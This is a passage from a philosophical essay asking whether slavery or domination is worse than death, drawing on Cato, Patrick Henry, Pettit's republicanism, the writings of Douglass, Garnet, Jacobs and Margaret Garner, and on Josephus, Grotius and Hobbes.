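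Yet Cato begs his friends to ask for Caesar's mercy, and advises his son Portius to retire to the family farm and be "obscurely good". Portius sees the difficulty that Augustine saw in the historical Cato, and says he hopes his father is not recommending a life he himself scorns, but Cato does not answer him. Soon afterwards, news comes that Pompey's son has raised Spain against Caesar, and that Rome might recover its liberty with Cato as its leader. This is too late for Cato, who dies without hearing the news, saying that he fears he has been "too hasty".

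### Patrick Henry and the hope of winning

The republican slogan is best known from the end of Patrick Henry's speech to a Virginia convention in March 1775, "give me liberty or give me death!" Nobody recorded the speech. William Wirt reconstructed it for a biography of Henry in 1817, mostly from the distant memories of old men, and according to Raphael (2015), in *Patrick Henry's "Liberty or Death"*, more than 1,000 of its 1,217 words are Wirt's own. Wirt's text is therefore better evidence of what Americans admired in 1817 than of what Henry believed. Henry may well have used the phrase, which was already common. Christopher Gadsden had put a Latin version at the head of a newspaper column ten years before the speech. But a merchant who described the speech two weeks after Henry gave it reported mainly insults, including that the king was a tyrant, a fool and a puppet.

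In *Give Me Liberty Or Give Me Death*, Henry asks whether life is so dear "as to be purchased at the price of chains and slavery". He also tells his listeners that they will win, because the colonists are "invincible by any force which our enemy can send against us" and God will raise up friends to fight beside them. Cicero similarly told the senate in his tenth speech that it had "a great and almost certain hope of liberty".

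As the earlier calculations about revolt showed, people who expect to win can sensibly fight even if they don't think slavery is worse than death. Cicero's willingness to fight is therefore almost no evidence of whether he would have preferred death to a life under Antony with no prospect of change.

Cicero answered that freedom was worth the risk even if the outcome of the war was uncertain. That doesn't show that slavery is worse than death, because an uncertain war can still be a good bet. A better republican reply is that the slogan "slavery is worse than death" deters conquerors. A conqueror usually wants living subjects who will work, pay taxes and obey. If a people has a reputation for preferring death to slavery, conquering them is less profitable, and threatening to kill them gives him less control. So citizens may have good reason to say that slavery is worse than death, and even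 to teach their children to feel that it is. But the slogan would deter conquerors just as well if it were false.

Henry also owned slaves. In a letter of January 1773, *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, he thanked a Quaker for an antislavery book, called slavery an "Abominable Practice", and admitted that he had bought slaves because of "the general inconvenience of living without them". He added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." He hoped for eventual abolition and recommended treating enslaved people with "lenity" until then. Raphael reports that in late 1775, when the royal governor offered freedom to slaves who joined the British forces, Henry sent a circular letter calling for "Constant, and well directed Patrols".

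If Henry thought slavery was worse than death for the people who lived in it, he was keeping people in that condition because it was inconvenient to do without them. That is possible, but more likely he never applied the slogan to them. In 1775 he used "slavery" to mean British rule over colonists like himself. Laborde (2025), in *Liberty, slavery and dependency*, observes that slavery was both a focal point and a blind spot for writers who understood liberty as independence. Lenity is an example of the blind spot, since these writers said that having a lenient master could not make anyone free.

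Others assumed that some people did not mind bondage. In remarks reprinted in an 1823 edition of Addison's play, Elizabeth Inchbald wrote that the play would always bore women, because "bondage, not liberty, is woman's wish".

Republicans can reply that hypocrisy does not refute an argument. If it was bad for Virginian planters to depend on the will of Parliament, it was far worse for the people they owned to depend on the planters' will, and Henry's own principles condemn him. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes Cicero as saying that liberty which is not equal throughout is not liberty at all. The reply is good on whether slavery was wrong, but less helpful on whether it is worse than death, because there the republicans were testifying to what slavery is like. Cicero and Henry had seen it at close range, but as people who benefited from it, and neither had been a slave.

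### The kindly master

The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have revived the republican idea of freedom without the prejudices of its earlier defenders. Skinner argues in *Liberty as Independence* that until the late eighteenth century English speakers widely agreed that being free means not being subject to arbitrary power. A very different understanding then replaced it. Pettit attacks the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference. Some historians doubt that the older idea passed from Rome to England unchanged. Arena, in *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome*, points out that the Romans associated *arbitrium*, the word behind "arbitrary", with rational choice within the limits of virtue and accepted norms.

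Pettit's classic definition, which *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes, has three conditions. One person dominates another to the extent that:

1. the first person is able to interfere with the second
2. the interference would be arbitrary
3. it would affect some of the choices open to the second person.

Pettit now defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. "Arbitrary" interference is unchecked, but need not be cruel or unfair. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, which people need to flourish in their society. They include managing their own affairs, associating with others and deciding where to live. The woman in the test case meets all three conditions, because her master can overrule such choices and answers to nobody.

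A master's restraint does not make his slave free. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit says that the Romans made this point with the example of a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire someone for speaking out about politics but chooses not to at election time. In Pettit's terms, the employee has latitude but not liberty.

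Some philosophers think the example of the kindly master proves less than republicans claim. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom as the absence of interference, say that this master's slave is unfree because the master probably would interfere if the slave stopped being subservient. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, goes further and argues that no one can be a slave master without interfering. On this view, a master's ownership restricts a slave before the master gives any order, just as a prison wall restricts a prisoner who is sitting still and a law restricts people who never break it.

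If Goldwater is right, the woman's master does interfere with her. All sides agree that she is unfree but disagree about why. Her daily life is the same either way. She still has her friends and her books, and calling her situation interference instead of domination does not make it any worse for her.

Pettit also proposes a test for whether people have enough protection from each other, which is that they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The law does not have to prevent every abuse, since social norms and the fear of disgrace may be enough to restrain the powerful. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on whether they feel it. A defiant slave who stares his master down still fails, because he has good reason to be afraid, while a free person who is shy passes.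 The woman in the test case also fails, even though she is never afraid.

On this theory, people can even be dominated without knowing it. Pettit describes someone who learns only afterwards that another person had the power to interfere in their basic liberties. He says the dominated person will recognise that they were "adversely situated" all along. So he thinks domination is bad for people whether or not they notice it.

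### Whether the theory ranks domination below death

None of this implies that domination is worse than death. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit compares dominated people with undominated ones, and domination with subordination, the position of social inferiority that his critic Niko Kolodny thinks is the real complaint. He does not compare domination with death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that non-domination is the paramount political value for republicans like Skinner and Pettit, which means that it is the most important thing for a state to secure. A government can put clean water before everything else without believing that people who lack it would be better off dead.

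Kolodny also objects that republicans worry about what might happen in some other possible world instead of what happens in this one. Pettit replies that a master's power is a fact about the actual world, and that it gives the dominated person two reasons for concern. She may suffer interference, which matters more the more likely it is, and she is under someone's power, which matters however unlikely interference is.

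Suppose the rest of the woman's life would be worth 100 to her without a master, and cruelty from a master would reduce that value by 200. If there is a 5% chance that he will turn cruel, the expected loss is 10, which leaves her with 90. The test case removes this risk and leaves only his power over her. For her life to be worse than death, that power alone would have to reduce its value by more than 100. Pettit says the power is objectionable in itself, which suggests that he would count it as a robust bad, but a robust bad can be small. He gives no reason to think this one is large enough to outweigh everything else in her life.

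A republican could say that only the most complete domination is worse than death. Pettit does treat freedom as a matter of degree, with the slave at the bottom. But married women were near the bottom too. As Engelsberg Ideas' *Conflicting ideas of liberty* explains, they were under their husbands' control until relatively recently, and on the republican view a kind husband did not make his wife free. Some of these women had terrible lives, but many surely had lives worth living. Much of the difference depended on how their husbands used their power, which people are supposed to ignore when they consider the example of the kindly master.

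Slavery is a poor guide to how bad domination is, for a similar reason. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that "lots of things are wrong" with slavery and caste, so their wrongness is "heavily overdetermined". Zuehl is explaining why these institutions are wrong, but his point also applies to how bad they were to live under, since the master's power was only one of the things that made them bad.

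Death would not give the woman what republicans value either. She would no longer have a master, but she would not be free in Pettit's sense, because that freedom means making one's own choices securely among other people. The republican remedy is to put the master under a law he cannot change at will, and this remedy can help her only if she is alive.

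## Liberty or death in the writings of the enslaved and the abolitionists

Cicero and Henry both owned slaves. In the nineteenth century, Black Americans, including several who had escaped from slavery, applied the slogan "liberty or death" to enslaved people, whom Henry had left out. They sometimes wrote that slavery is worse than death. More often they claimed that enslaved people who are ready to die can win their freedom. Someone could believe this and still think an enslaved life is well worth living.

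### Walker's question

David Walker, a free-born man from North Carolina who had settled in Boston, addressed enslaved people in his *Appeal* of 1829. He asked whether they would not "rather be killed than to be a slave to a tyrant" who takes the lives of their mothers, wives and children. *Is Violence Sometimes a Legitimate Right* (Laurent, 2017) quotes his further claim that killing a man who is trying to kill you is no more harm than drinking water when thirsty.

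Walker plainly expected his readers to prefer death. But the master in his question murders people's families, and Walker's remark about drinking water defends fighting back. So the passage supports resisting murderous masters but doesn't settle how death compares with slavery under a mild master.

On Laurent's reading, Walker also believed that revolt would show white Americans that Black people were their equals and not naturally servile. A rebel who died might then help those who survived, even if he gained nothing himself.

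William Lloyd Garrison, the white editor of the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator*, answered Walker in 1831 with a poem telling the enslaved "Not by the sword shall your deliverance be". Garrison opposed all violence, even in self-defence, and asked enslaved people to wait patiently for God's time, which he promised would come soon. Abolition took another thirty-four years, so someone who was thirty when the poem appeared would have been sixty-four, if they lived that long. Garrison did not spend those years enslaved, and whether waiting was good for those who did depended on how bad the years were.

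### Garnet and the Buffalo convention

Henry Highland Garnet, a minister who had escaped from slavery as a child, made a more radical proposal to a national convention of Black Americans at Buffalo in August 1843. He wanted the convention to send an address to the slaves in the delegates' name. No copy of the speech as he gave it survives, according to the Colored Conventions Project's *Henry Highland Garnet's "Address to the Slaves" and Its Colored Conventions Origins*. People now read the version he printed five years later, after what he called slight modifications.

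In that text, *An Address to the Slaves of the United States of America*, Garnet tells enslaved people to go to their masters, say they are determined to be free, and offer to work hard for wages. He tells them to stop working if the masters refuse, and says the masters will be responsible if they then start killing. Garnet says he does not advise "a revolution with the sword", because the slaves are too few and the spirit of the gospel is against bloodshed. The Colored Conventions Project's *Radical Black Activists and John Brown* describes the plan as a general strike, followed by a fight if the enslavers would not give way.

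A strike like this needs people who are willing to die. A planter can kill one man who refuses to work and frighten the rest back into the fields, but he cannot kill them all without ruining himself. Garnet ends by reminding his readers that they are three million. The first to stop work would have been in the most danger, and he does not explain how they could all stop at once when the law kept them from reading and patrols kept them from travelling.

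Garnet also says outright that death is better. He tells the enslaved that "You had far better all die—die immediately, than live slaves" and pass their wretchedness on to their descendants. This is as strong as anything in Cicero, but the mention of descendants complicates it. A couple might give up their lives to stop slavery from passing to another generation even if those lives were still worth living, and their deaths would be a sacrifice only because they had something to lose.

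Garnet's main argument is religious. God commands people to keep the Sabbath, read the scriptures and bring up their children in the faith, and slavery prevents all of this. Garnet concludes that it is "sinful in the extreme" to submit voluntarily, and warns that people who remain in slavery cannot be certain of heaven. If he is right, death cannot be given a value of zero, because what follows it could be far better or far worse than anything in life. His argument resembles the Stoic one about shameful orders, since in both the danger is what slavery makes a person do. But it is hard on the enslaved, because someone whose master locks away the Bible has not voluntarily given up reading it.

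Garnet calls it "the highest crime against God and man" to bring a person so low that he is contented with slavery, and says that slavery is complete only when this has happened. So he would not count the contentment of the woman in the test case in her master's favour. But he is describing people whose masters have kept them ignorant and embittered their lives, whereas she reads what she likes and understands her position. Also, a crime can be very grave without leaving its victim worse off than dead.

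The Colored Conventions Project's *Minutes of the National Convention of Colored Citizens* describes the debate. Garnet spoke for nearly an hour and a half and left much of the hall in tears. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland less than five years earlier, replied that there was "too much physical force" in both the address and the speech. He favored "trying the moral means a little longer". Garnet protested that the address only advised slaves to ask for their liberty and, if the master refused, to take it whatever the consequences. Douglass said that would lead to an insurrection, and that he wanted no part in bringing one about.

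Other delegates were afraid for free Black people. A. M. Sumner of Cincinnati, just across the river from Kentucky, said that adopting the address would be fatal to the safety of those living in the slave states and along their borders. On 18 August the convention rejected it by 19 votes to 18. That evening it agreed to reconsider, and two Rochester delegates who had voted against the address then said they had changed their minds. By the next morning many delegates had left, and those who remained rejected the address again, by 14 to 9.

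One of the fourteen was Thomas Pollock. Two days earlier, the convention had seated a fugitive slave from Virginia as a member, and then Pollock as a member from North Carolina. The minutes record that Pollock was there "under similar circumstances", so he too had probably just escaped. They do not give his reasons.

The delegates disagreed about whether the plan would work, whether it was moral, and who would suffer for it. Nobody in the recorded debate argued that slavery was better than death, and the vote is not evidence that the delegates thought so. They were also deciding whether to urge other people to risk their lives, which is different from risking one's own, as Douglass had already done.

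### Douglass and Covey

When Douglass was about sixteen, his owner hired him out for a year to Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking disobedient slaves. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (1845), he says Covey whipped him almost every week for six months and worked him until he lost even the wish to read. He sometimes thought of killing himself and Covey, but "a combination of hope and fear" stopped him. He walked several miles to ask his owner for protection, but his owner sent him back.

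Soon afterwards Covey tried to tie him up for another whipping, and Douglass fought back. They struggled for nearly two hours before Covey gave up, and he never whipped Douglass again in the six months they had left together. Douglass decided that however long he remained "a slave in form", he would never again be "a slave in fact", and let it be known that any white man who meant to whip him would also have to kill him. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), he explained the change by saying he had reached the point where he was "not afraid to die".

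Douglass remained legally a slave for four more years after the fight. In that time he worked for other masters, went to jail for a failed escape plan, and finally got away in 1838. But Covey could now lose Douglass's labour by trying to whip him. Suppose a year of that labour was worth 100 to Covey, and regular whippings would get another 20 out of him. Covey would whip a worker who submitted, but not one he had to kill first, because he would lose 100 for the sake of 20. Douglass also suspected that Covey kept quiet about the fight to protect his reputation, since a professional slave-breaker could hardly ask the authorities to punish a boy who had beaten him.

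This protection depended on Covey wanting Douglass alive. The *Narrative* also tells of Demby, a slave whom the overseer Gore killed in front of the others for refusing to come and be punished. Gore explained that if one slave refused correction and survived, the rest would copy him. If a hundred slaves were watching and each would work even slightly less after seeing Demby spared, the combined loss could give a master more reason to kill a defiant slave than to spare him. Demby was as ready to die as Douglass was, but he left no autobiography, because only people who survived defying their masters could write about it.

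A republican would add that Covey kept his power over Douglass. He could have changed his mind or called in the constable, and Douglass would have had no redress. Douglass partly agreed, writing in 1855 that a slave whom nobody can flog is "more than half free".

Douglass preferred death to slavery without hope of release, but he did not claim that slavery as such was worse than death. He says in the *Narrative* that before he was sent to Covey he often wished himself dead, and would have killed himself "but for the hope of being free". He says that in planning their escape, he and his friends did more than Patrick Henry, because they faced a doubtful liberty at best and almost certain death if they failed, and he adds, "I should prefer death to hopeless bondage." With some prospect of release, he thought his life as a slave worth continuing. The Rhodian in the cage thought the same of his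 own life, and Seneca called this unmanly.

Douglass went further in one remark, saying that the satisfaction of beating Covey was full compensation for anything that might follow, "even death itself". Like the couplet in Addison's play, this implies that a short time of freedom is better than a long time without it, but not that the long time is worse than death. In 1855 he also acknowledged that most slaves "prefer their lives, with flogging, to instant death". He complained that men like Covey could take advantage of this preference, but he did not say that the slaves were wrong about their own good.

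The fight also mattered to Douglass because, as he says in the later book, a man without force lacks "the essential dignity of humanity", and people can pity a helpless man but cannot honour him. The philosopher Bernard Boxill argues in *Fear and Shame as Forms of Moral Suasion in the Thought of Frederick Douglass* (1995) that resistance and moral persuasion can work together, because fear can make a slaveholder pay attention to people he has been ignoring, and shame can make him see what he has done to them. This would bring Douglass close to Walker, who also hoped that resistance would change white people's minds, and would make his disagreement with Garnet smaller than it looked at Buffalo. By 1849 Douglass was telling a Boston audience that he would welcome news of a slave revolt.

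Douglass's remark that dignity requires force is unfair to slaves who did not fight. Many had children whom a master could sell in revenge, while Douglass, at sixteen, had none when he fought. If he is right about dignity, they lacked it through no fault of their own, and anyone who thinks a life without dignity is worse than death would have to say that their lives were worse than death, a conclusion Douglass did not draw.

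### Jacobs and her children

Harriet Jacobs had two children when she ran away. She told her story under the name Linda Brent in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861). Library of America's *From American Antislavery Writings* (2013) recounts that historians long doubted the story, until the scholar Jean Fagan Yellin identified the people in it and verified the main events. Jacobs's master, whom she calls Dr. Flint, pursued her sexually from her early teens.

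Jacobs writes that "death is better than slavery" just after describing how she prayed for her baby son to live. She had sometimes wished that he would die rather than grow up a slave. But when he became very ill, she prayed for his life more earnestly than she had ever prayed for his death, and he recovered. She makes the remark while reflecting on the mockery of a slave mother praying to keep her child alive.

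Jacobs's prayers may have shown what she really believed, or love may have overcome her better judgement. A mother may want her child to live because she cannot bear to lose him, even if living is bad for him. But Jacobs's bleakest thoughts also came at bad moments. One came on the plantation of Dr. Flint's son, when she found her small daughter asleep under the house after days of crying, and thought how well it would be if the girl never woke. The next morning she put the girl on a cart and sent her home to her grandmother.

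Miss Fanny, a kind old white woman, made the same judgement about Jacobs. She told Jacobs that she wished the whole family were at rest in their graves, because only then would she stop worrying about them. Jacobs was already planning to give her that peace, "not by death, but by securing our freedom". Jacobs's grandmother, believing a false accusation from Dr. Flint's wife about Jacobs and Dr. Flint, told her, "I had rather see you dead than to see you as you now are." She was talking about disgrace, not about how Jacobs's life would go for her, and she took Jacobs back within days, after hearing the truth.

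Jacobs used Henry's slogan after her escape, when she was in hiding and in pain from a poisonous bite, and her relatives were advising her to go back and ask forgiveness. She writes that "Give me liberty, or give me death" was her motto and that she had resolved not to turn back. Like Douglass, she used the slogan to commit herself to a risk. She was trying to make Dr. Flint sell her children to someone who would free them, and she says she would not have accepted her own freedom if it meant leaving them in slavery. She writes that a childless friend had never held a baby of her own with the feeling "that even in fetters there was something to live for".

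Jacobs then spent seven years in a garret at her grandmother's house before she reached the North and her children, according to Standard Ebooks' description of *Incidents*. The garret was nine feet by seven, three feet high at its tallest point, and at first completely dark. Jacobs says she would have chosen it over her life as a slave, even though white people thought that life was easy and nobody had ever whipped her badly or overworked her.

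This is the best evidence in these books that a master's power can be worse than great physical hardship, but it is not evidence about power alone. Dr. Flint used his power to harass her, the garret offered some hope of escape, and she could watch her children play through a hole she had bored in the wall. She also says that during her years as a slave before she came into his hands, she had always been kindly treated and "had never wished for freedom".

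Jacobs thought that power over a person matters even without cruelty. Explaining why she took a white lover at fifteen, she writes that there is "something akin to freedom" in a lover who has no control over you except what he gains by kindness. She also describes a mother and six children who were treated well by their owner, a pious young woman. They lived in a comfortable home of their own with the children's father, a free man. When the owner became engaged, she warned them that her marriage might change things and offered to free them. They refused, saying they could not be so happy anywhere else. Her husband then claimed the children as his property. He sold two of the boys, took the eldest girl he still owned as a concubine and later sold her too. Another daughter lost her mind.

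Jacobs says that in their earlier life the family "had never felt slavery", and that they were convinced of its reality too late. Their story is a powerful argument against trusting a kind owner. But Jacobs also says she had thought there was no happier family in the town. Their owner's power over them may have made those years worse, but it did not make them worse than death. By contrast, an old woman whose mistress whipped her slaves from dawn until long after dark told Jacobs, "Day and night I prays to die".

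### Margaret Garner's daughter

In January 1856 Margaret Garner escaped from Kentucky to Cincinnati with her husband, his parents and her four children. When slave-catchers surrounded the house where they were hiding, she killed her two-year-old daughter and tried to kill her other children to keep them from being taken back. A federal commissioner returned the survivors to slavery.

Jacobs had wished for her child's death and then prayed for his life. Garner killed her daughter, and her case raises the question of whether anyone can judge that another person's life would be worse than death. Garner knew far more about slavery than the people who discussed her afterwards. Her daughter was too young to have an opinion. If the girl had lived, she might have formed her own view of whether her life was worth living, but only after years in slavery.

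The answer depends heavily on how bad those years would have been and how long they would have lasted. Suppose that each year in slavery would have been worth −10 to the girl and each later year in freedom +5. Ten years of slavery followed by thirty of freedom would total +50, and forty years of slavery would total −400. Living on would then be better for her than dying only if the chance of freedom after ten years were above 89%. If each enslaved year were worth −2 instead, the totals would be +130 and −80, and a 38% chance would be enough. Slavery ended in Kentucky in December 1865, when the girl would have been about twelve. Nobody could have known that in 1856, when the Supreme Court and Congress were friendly to slaveholders.

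Abolitionists mostly defended Garner. Her lawyer, John Jolliffe, wanted Ohio to try the adults for murder, and told the court that they would go "singing to the gallows" rather than return to slavery. He had a tactical reason to say so, since a murder trial would have kept the family in a free state, where a jury might acquit them or the governor pardon them. In a speech the next year, Douglass said that any mother who did as Garner had done should be "held and honored as a benefactress".

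Douglass's remark is hard to accept as a general rule. It would imply that Jacobs harmed her son by praying for him and nursing him back to health, though he grew up to be free, and that Douglass's own grandmother, who raised him, should have acted differently. He was probably talking about what slavery could drive a loving mother to, and who was to blame. He could be right about that whether or not the mother judged her daughter's future correctly.

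Garner lived for two more years and died of typhoid in Mississippi. Her husband said that before she died, she told him never to marry again in slavery, but to live in hope of freedom. She thought that hope was a reason for him, at least, to go on living.

### Hegel's slave and his critics

Fifty years before Garner's escape, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described slavery as the result of a choice between freedom and life. In a passage of *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people meet, and each wants the other to recognise him as an independent being. Each tries to prove his independence by risking his life in a fight. If one kills the other, the winner doesn't get the recognition he wanted, because the dead cannot give it. So the fight ends when one of them gives in out of fear of death and becomes the other's slave. The sociologist Orlando Patterson later described slavery in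 similar terms, as a substitute for death.

Hegel did not think that the slave had simply chosen badly. The master gets recognition from someone he despises, which is worth little to him, and he depends on the slave for everything he consumes. The slave works on things and shapes them, and so comes to see himself as someone with a mind and skills of his own. He can do this only because he survived. Hegel held that people win freedom by being ready to risk their lives, but he did not say that the slave would have been better off dead.

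In *The Black Atlantic* (1993), Paul Gilroy, a British scholar of Black culture, contrasts Douglass and Garner with Hegel's slave, who prefers bondage to death. Gilroy points out that Douglass preferred the possibility of death to going on as he was, and that it was Covey who backed down. He sees Garner's act as another refusal to accept bondage in order to live, and asks why the man turned his violence outward, against the master, while the mother turned hers inward, against her own child.

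Gilroy is right that Hegel's story fits American slavery badly. Nearly all the people in these books were born into slavery, and never lost a fight or accepted any terms. Nor did work make Douglass independent in the way Hegel describes, since Covey used it to crush him. But Douglass and Garner make an awkward pair, because Douglass chose to risk his own life and survived, while Garner's daughter faced certain death without having chosen it. One can admire Douglass's resistance to his master and still doubt that Garner's killing of her daughter was good for the child.

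Angela Davis, an American philosopher and activist, made a related distinction in her *Lectures on Liberation*, given in Los Angeles in 1969 while she was teaching a course on Douglass and other Black writers. She was criticising Jean-Paul Sartre, who argued in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that even a slave in chains is free, because he can always choose to try to break them. Davis took this to mean that a slave is free as long as he can escape his condition by dying. She objected that a slave who chooses death ends his slavery but is also "abolishing the very condition of freedom, life".

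Slaves also could not always choose death. In a passage of his autobiography reprinted in The Ethics of Suicide, Olaudah Equiano describes wanting to die on a slave ship whose crew watched constantly to prevent it. Sartre's defenders can reply that he meant only that a slave must always decide what attitude to take to his chains and what to attempt. That may be so, but then the freedom Sartre meant is close to the Stoics' inner freedom, which Covey's slaves had even on the days he whipped them.

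Davis thought risking death could serve a purpose. She argued that the choice between slavery and death can mean either slavery or suicide, or slavery or liberation at all costs, and that the difference is crucial. A slave who dies fighting for his freedom was trying to live as a free man. On her view, Garnet's strikers and Douglass both belong in the second category, although Garnet and Douglass voted on opposite sides at Buffalo.

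The woman in the test case could not do what Douglass did, because her master gives no orders and uses no force for her to refuse. Covey attacked Douglass, and Douglass's refusal to submit stopped the whippings. If she announced that she would rather die than obey her master, he might be more careful with her, but her days would go on as before and he would still have the right to overrule her.

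## The case for preferring life in subjugation

The historian Josephus wrote speeches on both sides of the choice between death and slavery. He had faced the choice himself and decided to live.

### Josephus and Eleazar

In AD 67, during the Jewish revolt against Rome, Josephus led the defence of Jotapata, a town in Galilee. The Romans took it after a 47-day siege, and he hid in a cave with forty others. The Roman general Vespasian sent officers, including Josephus's old friend Nicanor, to promise him safety, and Josephus decided to surrender. His companions asked how he could bear to live in slavery and threatened to kill him if he gave himself up. He tells the story in *The Jewish War*, in passages that Ethics of Suicide reprints, and includes a long speech in which he tried to talk them out of dying.

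Six years later a Roman army broke through the wall of Masada, a fortress above the Dead Sea held by a Jewish faction called the Sicarii. Josephus writes that their leader, Eleazar, persuaded them to die that night rather than let the Romans take them alive. Josephus counts 960 dead, including children whose fathers killed them. Two women and five children hid and survived.

Eleazar first appeals to liberty, arguing that his followers had resolved to serve nobody but God and could keep that resolution by dying. Josephus agrees that it is honourable to die for liberty, but only in battle, at the hands of those trying to take it away. When his companions say that they fear slavery, he answers, "Much liberty we enjoy at present!" They were already hiding underground with Roman sentries on every side, and death would not make them free. Eleazar could reply that it would at least keep them from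 becoming slaves, but that is a gain only if being a slave is worse than being dead.

Both men also appeal to God. Josephus calls life a deposit that God has placed with each person and may reclaim when he pleases. He adds that if it is right to punish a slave who runs away from a bad master, it must be impious to run away from God, the best of masters. This is an odd reply to companions who accuse him of accepting slavery, since it implies that everyone is already a slave. Eleazar says that God has condemned the Jews, citing a change in the wind that blew the fire back onto Masada's wall. Ladouceur (1980), in *Masada*, traces both arguments to Plato's *Phaedo*. Josephus uses Socrates' claim that people belong to the gods, while Eleazar uses the exception Socrates allows to the ban on suicide, when a god sends some necessity.

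Some of their arguments lead to implausible conclusions when applied to other cases. Josephus says that no animal seeks its own death and that the will to live is a law of nature. If that settled the matter, even a prisoner facing endless torture would have to go on living. Eleazar says that life, not death, is man's misfortune, because the soul is a prisoner in the body. If he were right, free people would also be better off dead, so this argument doesn't depend on Roman rule.

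Josephus's and Eleazar's predictions about what the Romans will do are more relevant. Josephus says it is foolish to kill oneself to avoid an uncertain death at the hands of the enemy, and compares this to a pilot sinking his own ship for fear of a storm. Eleazar expects torture for the men, rape for their wives and slavery for their children. He says the most miserable of the earlier captives are those still alive, "who have often prayed for death and are denied the boon". The defenders of Masada had refused a Roman offer to spare their lives, so he had reason to expect no mercy.

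Both predictions could be right. Vespasian wanted Josephus alive and had sent a friend to fetch him. But Josephus doesn't mention in his speech that the Romans had made their promise to him and not to the forty others. In the days after Jotapata fell, they had spared only women and infants there. His companions were therefore much more likely than he was to die at Roman hands, so his claim that this death was uncertain was more accurate for him than for them.

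They were not persuaded. Josephus then proposed drawing lots for the order in which they would die, and by luck or providence, as he puts it, he was one of the last two left. He convinced the other man to live. Vespasian later freed him. He became a Roman citizen and spent his last decades writing in Rome. Like Douglass, he could tell his story because his gamble had succeeded.

Josephus is also the only literary source for what happened at Masada. In *Eleazar's Second Speech on Masada and Its Literary Precedents*, Luz writes that scholars have long regarded Eleazar's speeches as inventions, and finds that much of the second resembles the stock arguments Greek and Roman writers used to console the bereaved. Ladouceur thinks Josephus also had a political motive. In Rome in the 70s, some of Vespasian's opponents revered Cato, who was said to have read the *Phaedo* in his last hours. By giving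 Eleazar lines from the same dialogue, Josephus could associate talk of liberty and noble death with Jewish fanatics.

The scholar Trude Weiss-Rosmarin has proposed that the Romans massacred everyone at Masada and that Josephus invented the mass suicide. Allen (2019), in *Josephus*, argues that historians can largely trust him because he often admits things that make him look bad, such as being afraid, keeping plunder and breaking the marriage rules for priests. This is a reasonable defence of his account of events, but he may still have invented the speeches. In his story, the speech about liberty leaves many listeners in tears and unwilling to die, and they agree only after a second speech that ends with the tortures awaiting them. Real people may have responded differently. Ladouceur suspects that Josephus deliberately played down the appeal of having no master but God, which may have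 been what the Sicarii cared about most.

### Grotius on life and liberty

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended submission on more general grounds in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). In the chapter *Precautions Against Rashly Engaging in War, Even Upon Just Grounds*, he discusses a debate among the peoples of Gaul about whether to choose liberty, by which he means a people's right to govern itself, or peace, by which he means a submission that saves it from extermination. He thinks reason favours peace, because life is "the foundation of every blessing" and so is worth more than liberty. He adds that God treats it as a kindness to let a people be enslaved instead of destroyed, and told the Hebrews through a prophet to surrender to Babylon rather than die of famine and disease. He compares the choice to that of sailors in a storm, who should throw the cargo overboard to save the crew.

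However, life is also the foundation of every misfortune, since a prisoner must be alive to feel the whip as well as to enjoy a meal. In his comparison with a storm, Grotius also assumes that liberty can be given up to save a life, as cargo can be thrown overboard. Cicero would have disagreed, because he said that a slave has no life at all.

The argument is strongest when a conquered people loses its self-government and little else. A farmer in Gaul who submitted to Rome might keep his land, his family and his gods. Liberty was one good among many for him, and he would have given up all the others by choosing death over submission. The woman in the test case has lost more than he did, but she too has kept most of what people live for.

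Grotius was also writing about peoples, which can outlive everyone who surrenders. Cyrus of Persia let the exiled Jews go home nearly fifty years after Jerusalem fell to Babylon. The Jews had survived as a people, but few of the adults who were taken to Babylon can have lived to see their release. Garnet also invoked future generations, but to argue for the opposite choice. Neither argument establishes what is best for the individuals who have to choose.

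Grotius made exceptions to his advice to submit. He quotes Tacitus's remark that war is a happy exchange for a miserable peace, and Livy's remark that peace with servitude is worse than war. He thought such exceptions were rare, and that a people should fight only if it had a good chance of winning or no tolerable alternative. He sided with Plutarch against Cato, whom he blamed for leading many brave men to their deaths for no useful purpose.

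### Obedience in return for life

Thomas Hobbes, writing soon after the English Civil War, described submission to a conqueror as a bargain. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, chapter 20 of *Leviathan* (1651), a defeated man promises to obey the victor, who may use the man's life and body as he pleases. In return, the victor lets him live and leaves him unchained. Hobbes thought the promise was binding even though the man made it out of fear. In his view, people form all governments out of fear, either of each other or of a conqueror. If fear cancelled promises, nobody would have a duty to obey any government.

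Hobbes distinguishes this man, whom he calls a servant, from a captive in chains, whom he calls a slave. The captive has promised nothing, so he owes nothing and may justly break out of prison or even kill his master. A soldier who begs for quarter has no bargain yet either. In Hobbes's words, his life is not given but "deferred till farther deliberation". He is safe only when the victor trusts him enough to let him move about freely.

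Even then the servant is not very safe. His master owns his goods and labour, commands his children, and can kill him for disobedience without wronging him, because the servant has agreed in advance to whatever the master does. A republican would call this complete domination, and Hobbes would not have objected. He admitted that people can imagine many bad consequences of unlimited power, but thought the alternative, a perpetual war of everyone against everyone, was much worse.

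If Hobbes is right about anarchy, people have a good reason to prefer a master to anarchy, but this does not show that life under a master is better than death. Hobbes took that for granted. He says the purpose of becoming someone's subject is to stay alive, and that everyone "is supposed to promise obedience" to whoever has the power to save or destroy them. He applies this even to a baby, who owes obedience to whoever feeds it, though a baby has made no promise and has not compared its life with anything. Hobbes attributes this choice to people because he thinks it is sensible, so their supposed consent is not evidence that it is sensible.

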